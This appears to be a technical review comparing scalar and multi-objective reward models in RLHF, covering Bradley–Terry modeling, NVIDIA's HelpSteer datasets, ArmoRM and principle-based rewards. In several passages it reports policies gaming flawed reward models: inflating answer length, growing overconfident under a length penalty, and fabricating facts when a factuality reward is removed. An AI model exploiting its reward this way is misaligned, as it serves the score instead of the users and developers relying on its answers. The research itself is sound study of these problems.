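# Multi-objective and fine-grained reward models versus a single scalar reward in RLHF

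## How RLHF turns human judgments into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as advice, explanations, summaries and conversation. The standard version uses these judgments to give each answer a scalar reward, a single number for its overall quality. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

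Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score, even when the answer is good in some ways and bad in others. For example, one answer to a medical question might be correct but three times as long as it needs to be, while another is friendly, brief and wrong. The difference between their scores reflects how much excess length counts against a correct answer and how much friendliness makes up for an error. Nobody specifies these trade-offs, which emerge from thousands of human choices and the way a neural network generalizes from them. Since 2023, researchers have tried scoring qualities such as correctness and length separately and combining the scores afterwards. Understanding how the standard method uses human judgments makes it easier to assess whether this solves the problem of weighing one quality against another or only postpones it.

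### From comparisons to a trained model

Much later work follows the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This gave the starting policy. (The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers.)
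2. For each prompt, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. On these the team fitted a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.
3. The policy generated answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to raise the score.

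The third step includes a brake. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The brake matters because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy free to go anywhere will find answers that the reward model overrates.

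RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, developers often use that check as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says RLHF is mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These are the cases where several qualities compete within one answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

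To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scalar rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by treating the annotator as a noisy judge, who perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The derivation assumes that people can compare any two answers and that their underlying preferences are never circular (for example, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

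Training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator did prefer it. If the annotator chose the other, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient is larger and in the opposite direction. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results, so a reward of 2.0 can only be interpreted relative to the other answer's score.

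Annotators only supply an order, but the size of the reward gap between two answers affects the trained policy. The policy that maximizes the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of one point multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7, and a gap of two points by about 55. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

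### What the label leaves out

Converting ratings into comparisons discards how far apart the ratings were. Suppose annotators rate one pair of answers 5 and 1 on a five-point scale, and another pair 3 and 2. After conversion, both pairs carry the same label, "first answer preferred." *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) uses nearly this example to argue for training on the ratings directly. The Bradley–Terry model can recover some of the lost information, since a 5 should beat a 1 almost every time and a 3 should beat a 2 only somewhat more often than not, but it needs several votes on each pair or many similar pairs.

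Ratings hide small differences between answers, while comparisons that record only which answer is better don't show when the difference is large. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had annotators rate each answer and then compare the same answers in pairs. The two kinds of judgment mostly agreed (correlation 0.90), but among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

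Annotators can also be asked how much better the preferred answer is. The NVIDIA team recorded this strength as 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying the loss by the strength modestly raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, from 91.5% to 92.7%. Subtracting the strength from the reward difference inside the loss, which requires a wider gap for a stronger preference, left accuracy at 91.5%. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early RLHF work collected preferences on an eight-step scale but then reduced them to a binary signal.

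The label also omits the reason for the choice, which is a greater loss than omitting the strength of the preference. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, stress that an overall judgment of a long answer doesn't show which aspect decided it or which part of the text was at fault. Standard RLHF attaches the reward to the last token (the last small chunk of text) and gives every earlier token zero, so if the second of six sentences is false, the training signal does not locate the error. OpenAI's contractors recorded separate judgments, such as whether an answer made up facts or gave harmful advice, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings alone.

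### How length stands in for quality

Comparisons don't record why an answer was preferred, so a reward model can learn the wrong reason. Imagine a dataset in which every preferred answer is better by one unit of correctness and also longer by 100 words. A reward model that gives one point per unit of correctness fits these comparisons exactly as well as one that gives one point per 100 words, because both produce the same reward differences and therefore the same probabilities and loss. The two models rank answers differently only when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, so more data of the same kind would not help. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem, in which many reward functions explain the same comparisons and a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

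Real preference data also favors longer answers, though less extremely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets and found that the longer answer was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. Despite this mild imbalance, reward models relied heavily on length, apparently because the pairs they learned most confidently were those where the longer answer was preferred. On one question-answering dataset, RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length.

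They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the model from before reinforcement learning in 56% of comparisons on that dataset, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models and may favor length, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on the first dataset, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length therefore probably added some content too.

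These were small models from 2023, but length bias persists in newer models and now takes different forms. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a 2026 paper, RLHF with a common current algorithm lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A method that rescales the reward to discourage padding raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no added length, so better answers did not require the padding. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a length bias in all five reward models they tested on school mathematics, but not always in the same direction. An older model gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalized length so much that they could score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

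The natural fix is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward, which Lamparth and colleagues tried on a three-billion-parameter model. Answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. With the penalty, the optimizer increased another feature that the reward model scored too highly.

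### Reward vectors, scalarization and the Pareto front

A reward minus a length penalty is already a sum of two scores with a hand-picked coefficient. A reward vector generalizes this by listing an answer's separate scores, one for each attribute (a named aspect such as correctness or verbosity). An attribute that serves as a training target is also called an objective. Wang and colleagues, whose reward model ArmoRM outputs such a vector, illustrate its appeal with a score that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length, a split that developers can change once they can see it.

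A vector does not rank answers, however, and the policy still needs something to maximize. Any rule that turns a reward vector into one number is a scalarization. The simplest is linear scalarization, a weighted sum $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_k r_k$ whose coefficients are the reward weights. Here are three invented answers, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
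|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long-winded | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| B: short, with a gap | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| C: long and mostly wrong | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Answer C loses under both sets of weights because A is more correct and at least as short. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Choosing between A and B requires judging which objective matters more, and the weights express that judgment. The weights can differ between prompts.

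An annotator torn between A and B might reasonably decline to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four responses: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the last two, because it gives a probability near one half both when objectives conflict and when the answers are nearly identical. The paper also proves that with two or more objectives, no model that meets its basic requirements for all four responses has a convex loss. Without convexity, a locally best fit may not be the best overall.

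Multi-objective reinforcement learning trained agents on vectors of rewards long before the idea was applied to language models, with trade-offs such as speed against safety in driving. It aims to find the policies on the Pareto front, a goal for which Drago and colleagues cite 2013 work by Roijers and colleagues.

### Attributes, places and people

Splitting the reward can mean three things. Splitting by attribute gives an answer separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Splitting by place scores sentences or reasoning steps separately, and can use a single attribute, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. A fine-grained reward splits by kind of error, by place in the text, or both, and the fine-grained RLHF of Wu and colleagues does both. Splitting by person means learning a different reward for each annotator or group, and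 a system can do that while still giving every answer one overall score.

The aggregation problem, how to combine several criteria or several people's judgments into one ranking, is two problems. The first is combining criteria, which even one person faces if they care about both truth and tact. The second is combining the judgments of different people, which arises even if each of them cares about only one thing.

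In standard RLHF, annotators weigh the criteria against each other, following the developer's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They prioritized helpfulness in the training data, then told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which changed the reward weights through the instructions.

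The loss function combines the judgments of all annotators. Suppose six out of ten annotators always prefer a short answer and four always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favor of the short answer. The gap would be the same if all ten annotators wavered, each choosing the short answer 60% of the time. In the first case, the model is trained toward an answer that four annotators would always reject, and the reward doesn't show this disagreement.

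How often annotators disagree depends on who they are. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training group almost as well as the choices of those inside it (69.6% versus 72.4%). But these annotators were contractors who had passed the same screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people, not to human values at large. For wider populations, Lambert cites impossibility theorems from social choice theory, which show that no rule for combining preferences satisfies every fairness condition at once.

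A reward vector does not solve this second problem. HelpSteer2 scores five attributes separately, but for the preference data Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair. They dropped the 10% of cases where even those three differed widely, and left another 22% out of training because the average was about zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the cleaning removed real differences of opinion along with the noise.

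## Reward models trained on error types and attributes

### Rewards for marked errors

Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark errors in a single answer instead of choosing between answers. Annotators read a question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer that a language model had written from those passages. They highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, highlighted claims that the passages did not support, and noted needed information that the answer left out. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

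From roughly 2,800 marked-up answers the team trained three reward models:

- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence, a stretch of text that ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of a sentence.
- The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It learns from pairs of answers in which one covers more of the needed information, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

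The policy then receives this reward for each token $a_t$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the position of that segment's last token, and $s_t$ is the text so far. A token therefore receives a score only if it ends a segment. The last term is the usual per-token penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The reward weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

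Under these weights, leaving completeness aside, a one-clause sentence that is relevant and true earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If it is relevant but false, it earns −0.2. If it is true but irrelevant, it still earns +0.2, so the policy gains by adding it. A true sentence with two irrelevant clauses earns −0.1. Wu and colleagues tried a range of weights and kept a set under which all three rewards rose during training. They did not ask annotators whether the resulting trade-offs were right.

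### The value of locating an error

Wu and colleagues used an experiment on toxic text to isolate the effect of rewarding each sentence instead of only the finished text. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic output, and used an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version of the reward was based on the toxicity of the finished text, while the other was based on how much each sentence lowered or raised the toxicity of the text so far.

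The sentence rewards add up to the negative of the finished text's toxicity plus a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from that constant, both versions therefore give any text the same total reward and differ only in when they give it. The team sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Rewards that showed where the problem was clearly helped, at least for a small model writing up to 48 tokens. Toxicity was the only attribute tested, so the experiment gives no evidence for splitting quality into several attributes.

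The question-answering task tests several attributes. Annotators compared answers from the fine-grained policy and a standard RLHF policy on 200 questions. They judged the fine-grained policy's answer better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. That is 61 wins to 49, and if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence on individual attributes is stronger. The fine-grained answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and they contained fewer factual errors. Standard RLHF also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more repetitive or irrelevant than they were before reinforcement learning.

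The standard method may have done poorly here because its reward model was weak. It picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow judgments are less ambiguous. However, a program built the completeness pairs by matching annotators' corrected answers to the passages, so those labels were probably more consistent than people's direct choices.

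### Rewards that compete

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward at a time. In the results below, relevance and factuality are the shares of segments in which the reward models found no error, and completeness is the average score.

| Rewards in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
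| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The rewards counterbalanced one another. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which is an easy way to avoid omitting information. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly without using the passages and produced fabricated information.

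Smaller changes to the weights also had large effects. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 and raised the factuality score from 0.760 to 0.860, but reduced the relevance score from 0.637 to 0.425. No setting was best on all three criteria. Developers can adjust the weights to control how the model answers, which Wu and colleagues present as a way to serve users with different needs.

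### Five ratings for every answer

The ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets apply to the whole answer and don't mark where it goes wrong. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then trained a language model with a regression head for each attribute, which is a small output layer that predicts the rating from the network's internal representation of the answer. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, each predicted rating can be interpreted on its own. For example, a helpfulness score near 4 means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt.

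Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept HelpSteer's five attributes in *HelpSteer2* but had at least three people rate each answer instead of one. The new dataset contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, most of them from stronger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, against 66.1% for the same base model trained on HelpSteer. Both models predicted the same five attributes, so the gain came from better data.

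The ratings in the two datasets also show how much the attributes overlap. Agreement between annotators in the table below is on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Initial agreement, HelpSteer2 | Final agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
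| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

In the first dataset, correctness alone accounts for about 73% of the variance in helpfulness (0.8525² ≈ 0.727). Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0%, so the last three add almost nothing to a linear prediction of helpfulness from correctness. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for about 89%. The NVIDIA team explains that stronger models nearly always write coherently, so how helpful an answer is depends on its factual accuracy. However, the same annotators rated both correctness and helpfulness, and someone who likes an answer may score it highly on everything.

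Verbosity carries separate information, but in HelpSteer2 it hardly predicts which answers people find helpful. It is mainly useful as a diagnostic, since developers can see when their policy is getting wordier. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model that must predict verbosity and helpfulness separately is less likely to confuse the two. A correlation near zero can also result from opposite effects on different prompts, for example if detail helps in a tutorial but hurts in a quick factual reply. ArmoRM accounts for this by letting the reward weights depend on the prompt.

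### Do people agree more on narrow questions?

Wu and colleagues report that annotators agreed more on each of relevance, factuality and completeness than on pairwise comparisons, as expected if overall quality is a vague notion. Two annotators agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of answers for completeness.

Raw percent agreement somewhat overstates how consistent these judgments are. Annotators called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, 85% agreement becomes about 0.6 on the scale in the table.

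HelpSteer2 shows the opposite pattern, with final agreement of 0.79 on helpfulness and 0.43 on coherence. Part of this gap comes from how NVIDIA cleaned the data. The team collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. An answer could stay in the dataset even if its coherence ratings varied widely, as long as people agreed on its helpfulness. The final figures therefore can't show that helpfulness is easier to judge than coherence.

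But the gap was there at the start, when agreement was 0.47 on helpfulness and 0.17 on coherence. A second statistical effect may explain part of this initial gap. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 in the final data, and when nearly every answer gets a high rating, chance agreement is high, so even small disagreements lower the corrected figure. Agreement on complexity and verbosity also started well below agreement on helpfulness, but this effect doesn't explain it, because their average ratings were near the middle of the scale.

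The two findings are compatible if agreement depends on how concrete the question is. Annotators can check whether a passage supports a sentence, but rating an answer's complexity from 0 to 4 depends on how each person interprets the scale. Wu and colleagues themselves credit their more concrete definitions for the agreement. They also used 15 annotators, chosen from about 70 applicants based on test submissions, while HelpSteer2 used about 1,000, and a small trained group tends to agree more on any question.

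### One output or five

HelpSteer2-Preference, which added pairwise comparisons to the same prompts and answers, allowed NVIDIA to test whether predicting five attributes makes a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained every version from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
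| Best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Adding four extra attributes did not help. The authors also see a practical advantage in a single output, because it avoids possible conflicts between five objectives and the need to find weights that combine them into one reward. Combining ratings with comparisons did help, which fits the earlier finding that annotators often prefer one of two answers with equal ratings.

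The differences are small, and the test gives no credit for scoring verbosity accurately, only for picking the better answer. On hard chat comparisons, the five-attribute model scored slightly higher, at 85.5% against 84.2%. The test shows that a model does not need attributes to pick the better answer, but it does not measure whether attributes help developers notice or correct what a policy is learning.

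NVIDIA used an adjusted version of the combined model for RLHF. The policy's score on Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user questions, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Average answer length on another benchmark rose from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The researchers argue that the extra text was useful, because the policy also improved on a test that corrects for length.

### Yes-or-no principles

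NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), extended human comparisons to more tasks and languages. A companion dataset, HelpSteer3-Feedback, contains comments that more than 7,000 annotators wrote on answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used those comments in *RLBFF* to bring back explicit criteria without fixing a list of attributes in advance.

A language model extracted the principles behind each comment, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability." For each principle, it recorded whether the answer satisfied it and cited the supporting words in the comment. The team discarded judgments that a principle was only partly satisfied, dropped the catch-all principle of helpfulness, and kept a principle only if every annotator who commented on the answer had raised a similar point. These filters cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 judgments, covering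 1,414 different principles. In a check on 126 samples, the majority vote of three volunteers matched the extracted judgment 88.9% of the time.

The reward model takes a prompt, an answer and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer satisfies the principle. Its reward is $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$, which is positive when "Yes" is more probable. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and differences of style, it scored 83.6%, against 78.5% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, the scores were 76.3% and 68.9%. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter base model, the advantage shrank to about one point on each benchmark.

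These comparisons gave the principle-based model an advantage because the evaluators chose a principle for each test category. For mathematics, they used "correctness of answer." For safety prompts, they used "safety compliance" when the model should prefer a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it should prefer a response that complied, so the the choice of principle gave away the kind of answer to favor. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, they used "ethical compliance." That principle's meaning is hard to connect to reasoning, so they may have chosen it because it scored well.

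Wang and colleagues also ran the model with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question. Its scores fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It kept about two thirds of its advantage over Bradley–Terry on RM-Bench, but only about a quarter on JudgeBench. A separate model, trained only to predict whether an answer was helpful, scored 79.9% and 71.4%. Training on many principles therefore helped modestly on RM-Bench when the test used only one, and did not help on JudgeBench. Much of the remaining advantage came from a person telling the model what to look for.

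The team also built PrincipleBench, a test made of answer pairs in which one answer satisfies a given principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other does not. The principle-based model chose correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the Bradley–Terry model, which was not given the principle. Answers that fail on one principle are usually worse overall too, so a scalar reward already captures most of what PrincipleBench tests.

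Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B against a principle-based generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and compared the result with training against the Bradley–Terry model. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the generative model and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. The gap is large, but the Bradley–Terry model could not reason before scoring, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of explicit principles from the benefit of reasoning.

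Each training prompt came with a single principle, so training needed no weighted sum. The principles were still weighted implicitly, because one that annotators mentioned often and in similar words shaped more of the training than one they seldom raised, regardless of which mattered more.

### NVIDIA's reward models in 2026

The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), trained on HelpSteer3, describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, gives each an overall helpfulness score, and ranks them. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched to a principle-following reward model to guide behavior on safety and on how the model describes its own identity. NVIDIA's training follows RLBFF, according to its *RLHF (Stage 3)* documentation.

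When a reward model judges an answer on several principles, developers again have to combine the results. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published in June, the reward model scores two answers on each principle and then forms an overall judgment, which is all the policy receives. The reward model learns how to weigh the principles rather than following a written rule. By October, NVIDIA had changed this method, and the training recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses the mean of the scores on separate rubrics (written criteria) instead of an overall score. NVIDIA also added new preference data and changed which answers it compared, so we can't tell from the finished model whether averaging was the better choice.

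Averaging the rubric scores is linear scalarization with equal weights. It makes the trade-off visible, but the weights then depend on how someone happened to divide the criteria. With one rubric for accuracy and one for style, each counts for half, but splitting style into tone and formatting raises its share to two thirds.

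## Combining the separate rewards: learned weights and parameter averaging

A reward model can learn the weights and change them for each prompt, so developers don't have to fix them in advance. For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues, a university team separate from NVIDIA's, trained one layer to predict 19 ratings of an answer and a small network to set the weight of each rating based on the prompt.

### From 19 ratings to one score

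ArmoRM starts from an existing scalar reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team removed its output layer and froze the rest, known as the backbone. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the backbone produces a list of numbers $f(x,y)$. A new linear layer $W$ learns to turn that list into the ratings $r$:

$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W^{\top} f(x,y) - r \big\|^2$$

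Since only $W$ changes, this is ordinary linear regression, and the team ran it on a CPU. The eight datasets contain about 585,000 examples. The 19 objectives include HelpSteer's five attributes, safety and code readability. No dataset covers all 19, so the loss skips missing ratings. Some objectives nearly duplicate each other. For example, helpfulness appears twice because people rated it for HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it for another dataset, UltraFeedback.

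Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would favor long answers. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - c_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $c_i$ so that the adjusted rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Because the correction is the same for every prompt, it can penalize useful detail on prompts that call for a long answer.

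A gating network then sets the reward weights. It reads the backbone's representation of the prompt, without the answer, and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

For example, answer A might score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a math prompt, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, so A wins by 0.83 to 0.54. For a risky prompt, it might use weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so B wins by 0.82 to 0.34. A ranks higher when helpfulness has more than about 64% of the weight.

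Nobody labels prompts with the correct weights. The gate learns them from about a million pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss with everything else frozen:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\gamma\,[R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)]\big)$$

Training on each pair shifts weight toward the objectives that favor the chosen answer. The learned multiplier $\gamma$ is needed because the ratings run from about 0 to 1. Without it, even a gap of 1 between two answers would give the better one only a 73% chance of being preferred. With the starting value of 100, a gap of 0.02 gives it an 88% chance.

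ArmoRM's weights are therefore learned from pairwise choices, just as a scalar reward is, although developers can inspect the weights. A third of the pairs come from UltraFeedback, so the weights partly reflect GPT-4's priorities.

### Did the gate help, or the data?

ArmoRM scored close to a model about 40 times its size on RewardBench in 2024, though NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter models overtook ArmoRM later that year. The overall score below also includes a category of older test sets at half weight.

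| Reward model | Reasoning | Hard chat | Safety | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (8B) | 86.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 99.4 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 97.3 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 96.9 | 89.0 |
| HelpSteer2 model (340B) | 93.7 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |

The Bradley–Terry model in the first row supplied ArmoRM's backbone. For a given prompt, ArmoRM's score is a weighted sum of the same features that this model used, so the improvement came from using those features differently. This doesn't show that the gate was responsible, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings. The gate's training data also included 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step math solutions, which may explain much of the gain in reasoning.

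Wang and colleagues credit both the ratings and the gate, but they report no experiment that separates their effects from that of the data. It would have helped to test ArmoRM with one fixed set of weights and to train a single scalar output on the gate's million pairs.

Later work reaches a similar score with less data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) puts two output layers on one backbone. One learns a scalar reward from comparisons, and the other learns a reward vector from ratings. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings.

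Unlike ArmoRM's training, joint training also updates the backbone, so each kind of data can improve the features that both outputs use. In a 7-billion-parameter model, joint training on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings raised the attribute ratings' RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9. In a smaller model trained on the same data, the scalar output's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0.

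The jointly trained models saw more data than the models trained on ratings or comparisons alone, so either the extra data or the joint training could explain those gains. Another experiment controls for this better. Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a multi-attribute model separately, averaged their scores, and used the average to optimize a small policy. Joint training worked better, according to scores from a larger reward model used in place of human judges.

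They also added an ArmoRM-style gate to an 8-billion-parameter version, which tied with ArmoRM at 90.4 on RewardBench using about one sixteenth as much data. The 90.4 average excludes the older test sets, so it isn't comparable with the 89.0 above. The two models had different starting points, so the tie does not isolate the benefit of joint training either.

ArmoRM's developers also wanted a reward model that people could understand. Its ratings and weights are readable, but the computation behind them is harder to interpret. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how much each of the network's 64 attention and feedforward blocks contributed to the reward. In a scalar model, the ten largest contributors for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical. In ArmoRM, the average overlap was between 0.50 and 0.58.

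Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multi-objective design, but the analysis bypassed the gate and used the plain average of the 19 objectives. ArmoRM's backbone was also trained as a scalar reward model and then frozen, so its internal blocks never learned from separate objectives. The difference must come from the output layer or from how the two backbones were originally trained. A large measured contribution also did not mean that a block mattered. When Nadaf swapped each block's activity between a better and a worse answer, the effect on ArmoRM's reward had almost no correlation with the block's contribution (−0.03 on average, from one pair of answers for each of three qualities).

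### The cost of choosing weights before training

ArmoRM's gate adapts the weights to the prompt, but not to the user who sends it. A policy trained on those scores also has to be retrained to change the trade-off. Wu and colleagues had to do this each time they tried different weights for relevance and factuality.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyzes what happens when a developer trains a policy with one set of weights and a user later cares about another. As the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy falls, the trained policy concentrates on whichever answer is best under the developer's weights. If the user's weights favor a different answer and $\beta$ is small enough, the user would do better with a system that chose among the possible answers after learning those weights.

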